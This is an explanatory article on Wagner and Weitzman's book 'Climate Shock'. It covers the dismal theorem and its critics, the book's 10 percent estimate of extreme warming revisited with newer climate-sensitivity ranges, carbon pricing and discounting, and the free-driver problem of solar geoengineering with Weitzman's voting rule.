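# Wagner and Weitzman's "Climate Shock": catastrophic uncertainty, geoengineering and other extreme risks

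## Weitzman's argument about extreme risks before the book, 2007 to 2014

*Climate Shock: The Economic Consequences of a Hotter Planet* is a 2015 book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. Wagner was then lead senior economist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, and Weitzman was a professor at Harvard. They argue that climate policy should depend more on the small chance of catastrophic warming than on the average expected damage. They estimate that, on the path the world was then following, the chance of eventual warming above 6°C was about 10 percent. They also warn that cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere is so cheap that a single country might do it regardless of what others want.

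The first of these claims grew out of a dispute that Weitzman began in 2007 with a paper on how to value catastrophes whose probability nobody can measure.

### Climate economics and its standard model

Economists usually judge climate policy by benefit-cost analysis, which compares a policy's cost with its expected benefit, the damage avoided in each possible outcome weighted by that outcome's probability. They usually summarize this benefit with the social cost of carbon, the present value in money of the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does. If that figure is $50, a measure is worth taking only if it avoids a ton for less than $50.

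Any such figure depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual global average warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, but could not exclude values well above that range.

The best-known model for the calculation is DICE, which William Nordhaus of Yale has developed since the early 1990s. It combines a model of economic growth with a simple model of the carbon cycle and climate, and finds the investment and emission cuts that maximise welfare over time. To represent the harm from warming, DICE multiplies output by a damage function, 1/(1 + aT + bT²), where T is warming in degrees. In the version Weitzman criticised, a was zero and b was about 0.0024.

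Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calculated that this formula implies a loss of 4 percent of output at 4°C and 19 percent at 10°C. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year for two centuries, 10°C of warming leaves people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9 percent a year. Yet at 11 or 12°C, according to a physiological study that Weitzman cites, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat would at times kill a person within about six hours. Weitzman granted that Nordhaus had fitted the curve to modest warming and never meant it for such temperatures, but a calculation that weights every outcome by its probability needs a loss figure for them too.

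### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reduced the problem to two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. The standard utility function in this literature makes marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption, equal to C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η = 2, someone with half as much consumption values an extra unit four times as highly, and someone with a hundredth as much values it ten thousand times as highly. Marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

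How much should people give up today to secure one sure unit of consumption in that future? The answer is the expected marginal utility of the future unit times a discount factor β. With growth written as Y = ln C, and f(y) as the probability density of growth, the price is

E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy.

If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the integral is finite and equals β·exp(−ημ + η²s²/2). Economists use this formula throughout finance and discounting theory.

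But nobody knows s. In Weitzman's analogy it plays the part of climate sensitivity, the multiplier that turns a given disturbance into a small change or a huge one. Suppose one has to infer it from n past observations, starting from a prior belief proportional to s^(−k), which favours no particular scale. One must then average normal curves over every value of s that the data still allow. The result is a Student-t distribution. In the middle it looks almost exactly like the normal, but far out its density falls only as |y|^(−(n+k)). That is a fat tail: the end of a distribution where probability falls so slowly that extreme outcomes keep real weight or, strictly, no faster than a power of the outcome's size. (Weitzman's 2009 definition is looser and admits the log-normal as well. The derivation does not depend on the difference.)

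As y falls towards minus infinity in the integral, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially while this density shrinks only as a power. Exponential growth eventually outweighs any power decay, so the integral diverges and the price of the sure unit is infinite. More data raise n and move the crossing point further out, but no finite amount removes it. Catastrophes are rare, so any record of the past contains too few of them to estimate the tail reliably.

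The result also doesn't require a normal distribution. It holds for almost any starting distribution, even one that would rule out unlimited losses if its scale were known, because uncertainty about the scale is enough to fatten the tail. Others had already proved parts of this. Weitzman combined them, drew out the consequence for climate policy and called the result the dismal theorem.

### Probability against damage, in numbers

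Weitzman's argument depends on how fast the probability of extreme warming falls compared with how fast the damage rises. In the 2011 article he fitted a fat-tailed distribution (the Pareto) and a thin-tailed one (the normal) to climate sensitivity. Both give a 50 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15 percent chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. The table adds the assumption, purely for illustration, that harm triples with every further two degrees.

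| Sensitivity of at least | Chance, fat tail | Chance, thin tail | Harm | Chance × harm, fat | Chance × harm, thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 8°C | 0.027 | 0.0003 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.0009 |
| 10°C | 0.014 | 0.0000007 | 9 | 0.13 | 0.000006 |
| 12°C | 0.008 | 0.0000000003 | 27 | 0.22 | 0.000000008 |

(Weitzman's printed table has 0.003 for the thin tail at 8°C, apparently a misplaced decimal; the fitted curve gives 0.0003.)

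An analyst using the thin tail can stop at 8°C and lose almost nothing, but with the fat tail each row counts for more than the one before, so no cutoff is safe. The two curves agree at the points used to fit them, and observations provide little evidence about which is right beyond those points.

But damage matters as much as probability. DICE's own losses run from 8 percent of output at 6°C to 26 percent at 12°C. If these replace the tripling, the products in the fat-tailed column fall from row to row. Weitzman accepted that a fat tail in temperature has little effect on policy unless the damage function is far harsher than the one in DICE.

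### The floor under consumption

An infinite price is useless as advice, so Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, D, below which society perishes as a starving person would. He based D on the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of death. This rate, λ, is measured in years of consumption. With η = 2, D = 1/(1 + λ). Studies of individuals suggest a λ of roughly 100, which makes D about 1 percent of today's consumption. Weitzman thought λ should be much larger for a whole civilisation, and a value of 1,000 makes D about 0.1 percent.

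The price is now finite, but it depends heavily on λ. On these assumptions, a society that faces a probability p of perishing would pay a share pλ/(1 + pλ) of its consumption to eliminate the risk. Weitzman's example has p = 0.005 and λ = 1,000, which gives 83 percent. With the same p, the share is 33 percent if λ is 100 and 98 percent if λ is 10,000. Nobody knows how to measure λ for a civilisation. The theorem's formal statement is that the price grows without limit as λ grows.

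### Nordhaus on the tail

Nordhaus circulated a critique in January 2009 and continued it in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), where he objected that the theorem needs an unusual combination of assumptions. Suppose that consumption itself has a power-law tail near zero, with density proportional to c^k. Expected marginal utility is then finite whenever η is less than k + 1, so a fat tail makes it infinite only if the tail is very fat or risk aversion is very strong. Weitzman's result avoids this condition because he places the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, a far more severe assumption.

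To see how fat the tail might be, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. They followed a power law with an exponent of about 4, or about 2.4 for the very worst collapses. With an exponent of 3, the price would diverge only if η were at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show. These data are useful evidence about national disasters but weak evidence about a planetary one, because the rest of the world kept functioning when a country's output collapsed. Six decades of data are also the sort of limited record that the theorem concerns.

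He also attacked Weitzman's climate numbers. Weitzman had averaged the upper tails of 22 studies, which gave about a 5 percent chance of a climate sensitivity above 7°C, and had then added the carbon that thawing soils would release. This addition matters much more at the top of the range than in the middle, because sensitivity equals 1.2/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks. The soils add about 0.067 to g, which raises a sensitivity of 3°C to 3.6°C and one of 7°C to 11.5°C. Weitzman's final, rounded estimates were a 5 percent chance of warming above 10°C and a 1 percent chance of warming above 20°C, which he called "unbelievably crude".

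Nordhaus answered that if studies are at all independent, their results should be pooled, which narrows the tail, whereas averaging their percentiles does not. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice data to derive an upper limit of about 12°C for climate sensitivity. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation between the two in the ice data must overstate sensitivity.

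In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) conceded that it is unclear how best to combine the studies, but thought the numbers disturbing even if the 5 percent chances were really 2 percent. A ceiling on temperature did not reassure him either, since nobody can say what 12°C would do to human welfare. He called Nordhaus's point about the narrow conditions "essentially correct" but disputed where the burden of proof lay. A gradual climate policy also rests on the assumption that the tail of welfare losses stays thin after allowing for all the uncertainty about the model, and he doubted that anyone could claim to know that.

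Nordhaus's fallback argument was that if the climate turns out to be highly sensitive, the world can find out and change course. Weitzman's position was stronger on the physics, because about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a century and 20 percent after a thousand years.

### Unlimited payment and the value of a catastrophe

The most damaging objection to the literal theorem was Nordhaus's asteroid example. He supposed that $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might end all consumption. Under Weitzman's utility function, society should pay even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. No society behaves like that, and it is hard to see why one should. In the published version of his critique, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines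 when benefit-cost analysis applies.

Robert Pindyck of MIT, writing in the same journal symposium, challenged the utility function. He argued that however poor people become, one more unit of consumption cannot be worth infinitely much to them. If its value is capped, the expected price is finite even with a fat tail. Pindyck also calculated that, depending on the cap, the fat-tailed distribution can be the preferable one, as Millner (2013) reports in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*.

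Weitzman's own figures illustrate how that can happen. With greenhouse gases at 800 parts per million of CO2e (all the gases together, expressed as the carbon dioxide that would warm as much), his thin-tailed distribution gives a 42 percent chance of at least 5°C of warming, and his fat-tailed one gives 38 percent. The fat-tailed distribution gives the higher probability only at more extreme temperatures, with 4.8 percent against 0.64 percent for at least 10°C. If most of the harm that counts has already happened by 5°C, the thin tail makes the stronger case for cutting emissions, so strict climate policy can be justified without fat tails.

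Antony Millner, then at the London School of Economics, sorted the objections by whether they survive small repairs to the theorem, and found that several do not. Some critics had pointed out that an infinite price for the first sure unit need not mean an infinite total payment, because the price drops once people have set something aside. Millner replied that no climate policy delivers a sure unit. If damage rises with the square of temperature and, whatever the policy, the probability density of warming falls with the inverse square of temperature, expected welfare diverges for any η above 1.5.

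Other critics relied on the fact that the climate responds slowly, so warming by any given date has a limit even if climate sensitivity is high. Millner accepted the physics but rejected the conclusion that it defeats the theorem, because that conclusion depends on damage functions like the one in DICE, under which people go on consuming even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at some finite temperature, the theorem holds again.

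Millner accepted the criticism of the utility function. Adding a constant ν to consumption inside the function keeps marginal utility finite at zero consumption. In his example, the price of the sure unit changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, and rather little after that. The price is no longer infinite, but choosing ν requires an ethical judgment about how bad the end of consumption would be. Asking individuals what they would pay does not settle the question. Millner shows that even if every person's utility has a lower bound, the sum across a population may have none, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate it.

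Millner also noticed that both sides had overlooked the role of population. They let consumption per head fall towards zero while the number of people stayed the same or did not matter. He called this "manifestly absurd" and proposed adding up, for everyone alive, the amount by which each person's utility exceeds a fixed critical level. Catastrophes then count for less than in Weitzman's framework, though the critical level is also open to dispute.

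### Tests in climate models

Whether any of this occurs in the models that governments use can be partly tested. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) ran the models DICE, FUND and PAGE 100,000 times each with randomly drawn parameters, and measured how quickly the tail of the resulting social cost of carbon thins out. On their index, a value below 1 means that the average does not exist, as the theorem predicts.

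The index was far above 1 for DICE, at about 9 with a rate of time preference of 1 percent and η = 1, and was about 3.5 for PAGE. For FUND it was about 0.6 with extra weight on losses in poorer regions and about 1 without it, but it rose above 1 when the rate of time preference was 3 percent. In a 2014 test, the same authors had already found that average welfare in FUND does not converge as the number of runs increases. For 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon, the index was slightly above 1, too close to rule the theorem out.

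The results of these tests depend partly on the modellers' assumptions. PAGE draws its parameters from distributions with upper and lower limits, so its tail could hardly be fat. Anthoff and Tol attribute the difference between DICE and FUND to the damage function. DICE treats damage as a fraction of consumption, whereas FUND subtracts damage from consumption and can therefore use it all up. This supports Weitzman's complaint that a modeller's casual choice of formula can determine the result. It also shows that the problem does not arise in every model, and Anthoff and Tol did not find it at the discount rates used in recent official American estimates.

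### What Weitzman kept

By 2011 Weitzman had stopped defending the infinity in his argument, calling it "a side show", and described his mathematical form as somewhat arbitrary. He had already denied that his argument supported people who expect a meltdown unless radical change comes almost immediately, and he wrote in 2009 that the worst outcomes will probably never happen. He still supported benefit-cost analysis, but wanted it done with several damage functions and presented with less confidence.

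Weitzman still argued that a policymaker who thinks the fat-tailed and thin-tailed analysts are equally likely to be right should not split the difference between them, just as a homeowner with conflicting advice about fire insurance should not toss a coin. In both cases, one error would be much worse than the other. Fat tails therefore favour deeper cuts in emissions than the standard analysis recommends, though he admitted that the theory did not show how much deeper.

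## The book's case for climate policy as insurance, and how it has fared since 2015

In *Climate Shock*, written for a general audience, Wagner and Weitzman (2015) turned the argument about tails into a single probability, about a 10 percent chance that the world eventually warms by more than 6°C. They point out that people insure against house fires and car crashes, which are much less likely. They want the world to pay a carbon price of at least $40 a ton as its insurance premium.

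### Where the 10 percent comes from

The calculation, given in the book's endnotes, starts from the IPCC's 2013 report, which called a climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C "likely". In the IPCC's vocabulary that means a probability of at least 66 percent, and its scientists could have written "very likely" if they had been more than 90 percent sure. Wagner and Weitzman took the midpoint between 66 and 90 percent, which is 78 percent, and assigned 11 percent to values below 1.5°C and 11 percent to values above 4.5°C. They then drew a log-normal curve through those two points. The logarithm of climate sensitivity follows a bell curve in this distribution, so sensitivity can't be negative but can be very high. The median is 2.6°C.

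Wagner and Weitzman took their greenhouse gas concentration from the International Energy Agency, which expected about 700 ppm of CO2e by 2100 if governments kept the promises they had made by 2014. Going from the preindustrial level of 280 ppm to 700 ppm takes log₂(700/280) = 1.32 doublings, so eventual warming is 1.32 times climate sensitivity. Warming therefore exceeds 6°C if climate sensitivity exceeds 6/1.32 = 4.54°C, which has a probability of 10.6 percent on their curve. The same calculation gives a 2.7 percent chance of exceeding 6°C at 550 ppm and a 17.3 percent chance at 800 ppm.

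The threshold of 4.54°C is almost exactly the point above which the authors had already placed 11 percent of the probability, so their headline figure is very nearly an input, and the shape of the tail hardly affects it. A thin-tailed normal curve through the same two points would give 10.4 percent. The tail matters more at lower concentrations. At 550 ppm, the normal curve gives about 0.5 percent, less than a fifth of the log-normal figure. At 700 ppm, the interpretation of "likely" matters more than the shape of the tail. If "likely" means 70 percent instead of 78, the authors' table shows a 14.6 percent chance of passing 6°C.

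The 10 percent also refers to eventual warming, and the 2100 date applies only to the concentration. Temperature takes many decades or centuries to settle, and the calculation holds the concentration at 700 ppm throughout, which would require people to keep emitting. By a rule of thumb in the notes, about 70 percent of the peak excess of carbon dioxide is still in the air a century after emissions stop. If the other gases behaved the same way, 700 ppm would fall to 574 ppm, where the book's curve gives a chance of under 4 percent. Slow changes such as shrinking ice sheets would add to the warming, and one study the authors cite puts the full response over millennia at 6 to 8°C per doubling. In *Nightmare Climate Scenarios* (2021), Wagner recalled that the tail seemed theoretical and far off even to Weitzman, who worried more about present-day extreme weather.

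### What 6°C would cost

Modellers fit their damage curves to modest warming, so the estimated loss at 6°C depends on which curve they extend. Wagner reproduced the book's comparison of two curves in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The True Cost of Carbon* (2022). One is quadratic, like the curve in DICE, and the other is exponential. At 4°C, both curves give a loss of 4 percent of world output. At 6°C, the quadratic curve gives 9 percent and the exponential curve gives 30 percent.

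The exponential curve shows how little the data at low temperatures restrict what one can assume about damages at high ones. Wagner and Weitzman don't claim that it is the right curve, and it would be hard to defend as a forecast. Extended a little further, it implies damages equal to all of world output at 7.2°C, and the book's distribution gives that outcome a probability of nearly 5 percent at 700 ppm.

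Wagner and Weitzman make two further criticisms of how standard models treat climate damage. Most models let the economy grow undisturbed and then subtract damage as a share of that year's output. If heat instead slows growth by making people less productive, the losses compound, and one study cited in the book's notes found that even a modest effect on growth raises the social cost of carbon enormously. The models also multiply damage by output, which implies that more of other goods can make up for lost food or ecosystems. Weitzman preferred to subtract damage separately because he thought extra electronics would not adequately compensate for a failed harvest.

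Whether the dismal theorem applies to the book's numbers also depends on the damage curve. The authors concede in an endnote that a log-normal distribution is not strictly fat-tailed, since its tail falls faster than any power of temperature (though more slowly than an exponential). If consumption is proportional to 1/(1 + bT²), as it is in DICE, marginal utility, C^(−η), grows roughly as T^(2η). Every power of a log-normal variable has a finite average, so the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. If instead the logarithm of consumption falls in proportion to temperature, so that C = e^(−γT) for some positive γ, marginal utility is e^(ηγT). Its average over a log-normal T is infinite however small γ is, so the theorem's result returns.

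An earlier simulation supports this. In *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010) put both a fat-tailed climate sensitivity and a steeper damage curve into the DICE model, and found that disastrous economic outcomes occurred only when the two were combined. The book gives a probability for extreme climate sensitivity but can only illustrate the steeper damages.

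### Discounting and the $40 floor

The worst damage is a century or more away, so its present value depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future money. Suppose the right rate is either 1 percent or 7 percent, with even odds. At 1 percent, $100 of damage in a hundred years is worth $37 today, and at 7 percent it is worth 9 cents. The correct method is to average these two present values, which gives about $18. Averaging the rates instead, and discounting at 4 percent, would give $1.80, a tenth as much.

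A single rate of about 1.7 percent would give the same result. For damage two hundred years away, the equivalent rate would be about 1.3 percent. As the damage gets further off, the 7 percent case contributes less to the average, and the equivalent rate gets closer to the lowest one that might be right. France and the United Kingdom already used declining rates for public projects when the book came out.

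Wagner and Weitzman took another argument about discounting from Robert Litterman, a specialist in financial risk. If climate damage is greatest when the economy is otherwise thriving, a policy that prevents it mainly helps people who are already rich, and its benefits should be discounted at a high rate. If catastrophic warming makes people poor, the policy helps most when help is worth most, and the rate should be lower than the return on safe government bonds. They call climate policy insurance in this second sense. Unlike fire insurance, a carbon price doesn't pay anyone after a disaster, but its benefits would be concentrated in the worst outcomes. Whether the catastrophic case outweighs the other is disputed, and they cite the economist Christian Gollier for the view that it doesn't.

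The $40 figure comes from the American government's central estimate of the social cost of carbon, not from the tail argument. That estimate was $37 in 2007 dollars for a ton emitted in 2015, averaged over three models at a discount rate of 3 percent. Nordhaus's estimate was about $20, mostly because he used a higher discount rate of about 4.2 percent. Wagner and Weitzman treat $40 as a floor because the models leave out many kinds of damage and give little weight to catastrophe. This is reasonable but not proven, since they acknowledge in the notes that some of the missing effects could lower the figure. The world was far from charging either price, and they estimated that governments were subsidising fossil fuels by about $15 for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted.

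### What reviewers made of it

The most telling review came from Nordhaus, who had disputed Weitzman's theorem for several years. In The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Wagner and Weitzman argue convincingly that tail events "are the ones we should worry about most". He also noted that they describe no specific scenario leading to catastrophe because, in their view, nobody can know what form it would take or how large it would be. Their reason is fair, but it leaves the harm at 6°C a matter of judgment, with no mechanism that anyone could test.

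Nordhaus was more concerned that countries would free-ride, benefiting from others' emissions cuts while leaving them to pay. He estimated that if each country counted only the damage to itself, the average carbon price would be nearer $4 than $40. He proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members.

Newspaper columnists embraced the insurance argument. Martin Wolf, in his *Financial Times* column *Why climate uncertainty cries out for action*, saw the treatment of uncertainty as the book's main contribution. He argued that the question is how sure anyone can be that nothing bad will happen, and that sceptics have it backwards. Peter Orszag, a former White House budget director, argued in a column carried by Insurance Journal that the main reason to act should be the risk of catastrophe rather than the expected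 warming.

The economist Geoffrey Heal gave the argument its most careful academic support. Wagner and Weitzman's web page for the book quotes him as saying they were "very good at arguing that uncertainty is not an excuse for doing nothing". But in *The Economics of the Climate*, Heal (2017) also concluded that models combining climate and economy are not accurate enough to supply numbers, and that the case for action has to rest on aversion to risk and to ambiguity, meaning unknown probabilities. That supports the idea of insurance but leaves much less reason to trust the $40 figure. According to the American Economic Association's *What should we do about climate change?* (2017), Heal also noted that the falling cost of solar and wind power was making it cheaper to avoid a catastrophe.

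Richard Tol, who developed the FUND model, called the notion of existential risk from climate change "laughable". Wagner and Weitzman replied in a letter, *Climate change and risk management*, that the link between high greenhouse gas concentrations and high temperatures is deeply uncertain, and that the link between high temperatures and damage is even more uncertain. Neither side had evidence about 6°C of warming that could settle the matter.

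The most detailed attack appeared in *Regulation*, the magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The reviewer thought the probabilities behind the 10 percent figure were sketchy, and quoted the climate scientist Judith Curry on a series of studies that used observed warming and found lower climate sensitivity than models do. The book's curve allows for those studies to some extent, since it gives an 11 percent chance that sensitivity is below 1.5°C. However, the IPCC later raised the bottom of its sensitivity range.

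The reviewer also accused Wagner and Weitzman of keeping their doubts in the endnotes, with some justification. A reader of the main text alone wouldn't learn that the distribution isn't strictly fat-tailed, or how much depends on the meaning of "likely". The reviewer's main example is weaker. Wagner and Weitzman write in the text that recent research suggests "more and bigger storms", and in the note that the number of hurricanes may not change. But the same note also cites newer work that predicts more of them.

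Another objection is that policy could wait ten or twenty years while we learn more. Carbon dioxide stood at 400 ppm and was rising by 2 ppm a year, so by the reviewer's arithmetic it would reach 700 ppm in 2165. That calculation leaves out the other greenhouse gases and any increase in the yearly rise. The better reply is that waiting does harm even at 2 ppm a year, since twenty years would add 40 ppm that takes centuries to disappear. In the book's table, going from 550 to 600 ppm raises the chance of passing 6°C from 2.7 to 4.9 percent. Wagner and Weitzman's own notes contain a stronger argument for waiting. They cite Gerard Roe and Yoram Bauman, who found that the most extreme warming would also take the longest to arrive, so a fat tail may not cost very much after discounting.

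### Climate sensitivity and emissions since 2015

The range from 1.5 to 4.5°C dates from an American report of 1979. By 2018, when Wagner and Zeckhauser discussed it in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty*, it had lasted almost four decades, apart from a brief change in 2007. The IPCC narrowed it in its 2021 report, which gave 2.5 to 4°C as the likely range and 2 to 5°C as the very likely range (a probability of at least 90 percent).

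The table below applies the book's method to those ranges. The first column of results comes from the book's notes. The other two are new calculations, not published estimates. They use the same kind of log-normal curve, fitted so that 66 percent of the probability lies between 2.5 and 4°C in one column and 90 percent lies between 2 and 5°C in the other.

| CO2e concentration | Chance of eventually passing 6°C, book | Same, from 2.5–4°C at 66% | Same, from 2–5°C at 90% |
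|---|---|---|---|
| 550 ppm | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 600 ppm | 4.9% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 650 ppm | 7.6% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 700 ppm | 10.6% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| 800 ppm | 17.3% | 18.0% | 20.9% |

Newer ranges for climate sensitivity are narrower than the book's but centred on a higher value, about 3.2°C instead of 2.6°C. The book's figure for the risk of 6°C of warming is still fairly accurate at 700 ppm. At 550 ppm most of the estimated risk has gone, because warming would reach 6°C only if climate sensitivity were above 6.2°C, which scientists now think very improbable. At 800 ppm the risk is slightly higher than in the book.

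Individual studies still disagree enough to change these numbers substantially. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues used evidence from the last ice age to argue that climate sensitivity is very likely between roughly 2 and 4°C, which would cut the chance at 700 ppm to one or two percent. In 2025 James Hansen and colleagues argued that sensitivity is about 4.5°C, which would raise that chance to nearly 50 percent. Hansen's estimate is well above the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C, and the IPCC's range is the safer basis for policy, but such a wide dispute gives some support to the book's view of the uncertainty.

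The outlook for emissions has improved too. In its 2025 *Emissions Gap Report*, the UN Environment Programme projected warming of about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. Eventual warming has to be estimated separately. The IPCC's middle scenario reaches a similar temperature in 2100, with greenhouse gases and other influences that together warm the planet about as much as 620 to 650 ppm of CO2e. At that level, the chance of eventually passing 6°C is between 2 and 6 percent by the two newer calculations. The book's 10 percent is therefore too high for the present path, though the remaining risk is still larger than many that people insure against.

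### Pricing the risk

Wagner later worked with Litterman and the financial economist Kent Daniel on what such insurance should cost. They identified a flaw in the standard utility function, which uses a single number, η, for both aversion to risk and reluctance to let consumption differ between generations. Raising η makes catastrophe look worse but sacrifice for richer descendants less worthwhile, and the second effect can cancel the first. Their 2019 model separates the two attitudes. Wagner's slides for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy show that the separation makes no difference when risk aversion is low (about 1.1) and a large difference when it is above about 3.

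The resulting carbon price starts high and declines, whereas in DICE it starts low and rises. Early cuts are worth the most because much about the damage is still unknown. Insurance becomes less valuable as people learn more and cutting emissions gets cheaper. This is a direct argument against the *Regulation* reviewer's suggestion to wait until more is known, but it depends on a degree of risk aversion that not every economist accepts.

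Official estimates of the social cost of carbon have mostly risen above the book's floor of $40 a ton. The first Trump administration used $1 to $7, and the Biden administration began in 2021 with an interim figure of about $50. New York State adopted $125, using a discount rate of 2 percent instead of 3. Wagner argued for more than $100, citing his work with Simon Dietz and others, which found that climate tipping points (thresholds beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet sustains itself) raise the social cost of carbon by 27 to 43 percent. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency settled on $190 for a ton emitted in 2020, also at 2 percent. These increases come more from lower discount rates and newer damage studies than from explicit allowance for catastrophe, so they support the $40 floor more than they support the book's argument about tail risks. In January 2025 the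 second Trump administration withdrew the federal working group's estimates.

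## The free-driver problem of solar geoengineering, 2012 to 2026

Solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, is the only known way to bring the global temperature down within a year or two, so a government facing extreme warming would be tempted to try it. In *Playing God*, a 2012 essay in *Foreign Policy*, Wagner and Weitzman argued that its low price makes it dangerous, because one frightened country could afford to act alone.

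### Pinatubo and the price of cooling

Wagner and Weitzman's evidence that solar geoengineering would work is the June 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. It shot about 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed a reflective haze. Over the next year the planet cooled by about 0.5°C, roughly as much as it had warmed since the industrial revolution. In *Bailing out the planet*, an excerpt from *Climate Shock*, they write that the eruption offset the effect of some 585 billion tons of carbon dioxide, about 30,000 times the weight of the sulfur dioxide.

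The 585 billion tons is all the extra carbon dioxide in the air at the time. Wagner and Weitzman calculate it in the book's notes from the rise in concentration from 280 to 355 ppm. Their 2012 essay gave 1,100 billion tons. The ratio of 30,000 makes sulfur look more powerful than it is, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while the sulfur particles fall out within a year or two and someone has to replace them.

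Even so, the cost is low. Wagner and Weitzman put the direct engineering cost of returning to preindustrial temperatures at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, perhaps to keep a few dozen planes flying around the clock. In the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Governance of the Deployment of Solar Geoengineering* (2018), David Keith and Peter Irvine, then geoengineering researchers at Harvard, estimated that less than $10 billion a year would offset half the warming influence of doubled carbon dioxide. Offsetting all the warming influence of carbon dioxide at 700 ppm, the level the book uses, would take about two and a half times as much cooling. If the cost rose in proportion, it would be up to $25 billion a year, which a large economy could still afford.

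The book compares pennies per ton for geoengineering with $40 of damage per ton of carbon dioxide. Spread over the 940 billion extra tons in the air when the book appeared, $10 billion a year is about one cent per ton. That cost recurs every year while the carbon dioxide stays in the air, so it reaches about $2 per ton over two centuries, still far below $40. The geoengineering figures leave out monitoring and side effects, such as damage to the ozone layer and shifts in rainfall. The particles also would not reduce the ocean acidification that carbon dioxide causes.

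The low cost of solar geoengineering reverses the usual problem of climate policy. Suppose an emissions cut costs a country $100 billion and brings the world $300 billion in benefits, of which the country itself gets $30 billion. The country won't make the cut, and will hope to free-ride on others. Now suppose that cooling the planet costs the same country $5 billion and brings it $30 billion in benefits. It will go ahead alone, even if the cooling does $100 billion of harm elsewhere. Wagner and Weitzman call such a country a free driver, meaning one that can cheaply impose an outcome on everyone, whatever the others prefer.

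Two critics of the book thought this fear misplaced. The *Regulation* reviewer found it odd for economists to complain that a solution is too cheap, and pointed out that countries would also disagree about the temperature a carbon tax should aim for. They would, but no country can set the world's temperature with its own carbon tax, and one might be able to with a fleet of planes. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *I Win My Climate Shock Bet* on Bet On It, called Wagner and Weitzman's rejection of geoengineering childish and asked whether they really expected tropical countries to freeze everyone else to death. Their argument doesn't require that, because a free driver stops at the temperature it likes best, and the harm depends on how far that is from what others want.

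### Weitzman's model and the voting rule

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) turned the idea into a small mathematical model. Each country i has a preferred amount of cooling, x_i. If the actual amount y is higher, each of its citizens suffers a loss of λ(y − x_i). If y is lower, the loss is (1 − λ)(x_i − y). The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how bad overcooling is compared with undercooling. The model assumes that cooling is free, that any country can add to it, and that no country can reduce it. The country that wants the most cooling therefore determines the total, so y equals the highest x_i.

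Five hypothetical countries with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C of cooling. Left to themselves, they end up with 1.5°C. The best amount minimizes the weighted sum of undercooling and overcooling, measured against what each country wants. Weitzman, "somewhat arbitrarily", counted overcooling as three times as harmful as equal undercooling, so λ is 3/4. The last column of the table reverses his weights.

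| Cooling | Total shortfall | Total excess | Harm if excess counts triple | Harm if shortfall counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.2°C | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.5°C | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.8°C | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 1.5°C | 0 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

With Weitzman's weights the best amount is 0.2°C, and free driving does nearly five times as much harm.

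He then showed that a voting rule can lead to the best amount of cooling. Under his rule, raising the amount requires 75 percent of the votes, and lowering it requires only 25 percent. Four of the five countries want to go from 0 to 0.2°C, so that proposal passes with 80 percent. Only three want to go further, so the next proposal fails with 60 percent. One country wants to go back down, but its 20 percent of the votes isn't enough.

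The rule works because a small extra step of cooling brings one unit of benefit to each person who wants more and does three units of harm to each person who doesn't. If a share p of the population wants more, the step is worth taking when p exceeds 3(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds 75 percent. Weitzman thought free driving might be slightly easier to govern than free riding because nobody has to agree first on who pays.

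But the result depends heavily on the weights. If undercooling is three times as bad as overcooling, as it might be for countries facing failed harvests, the best amount is 0.8°C, and free driving is much better than no cooling. If the two are equally bad, the best amount is 0.5°C, and a simple majority will choose it. Wagner seems to have moved towards that position, since a summary on Wagner's website states that errors of commission and omission deserve equal weight.

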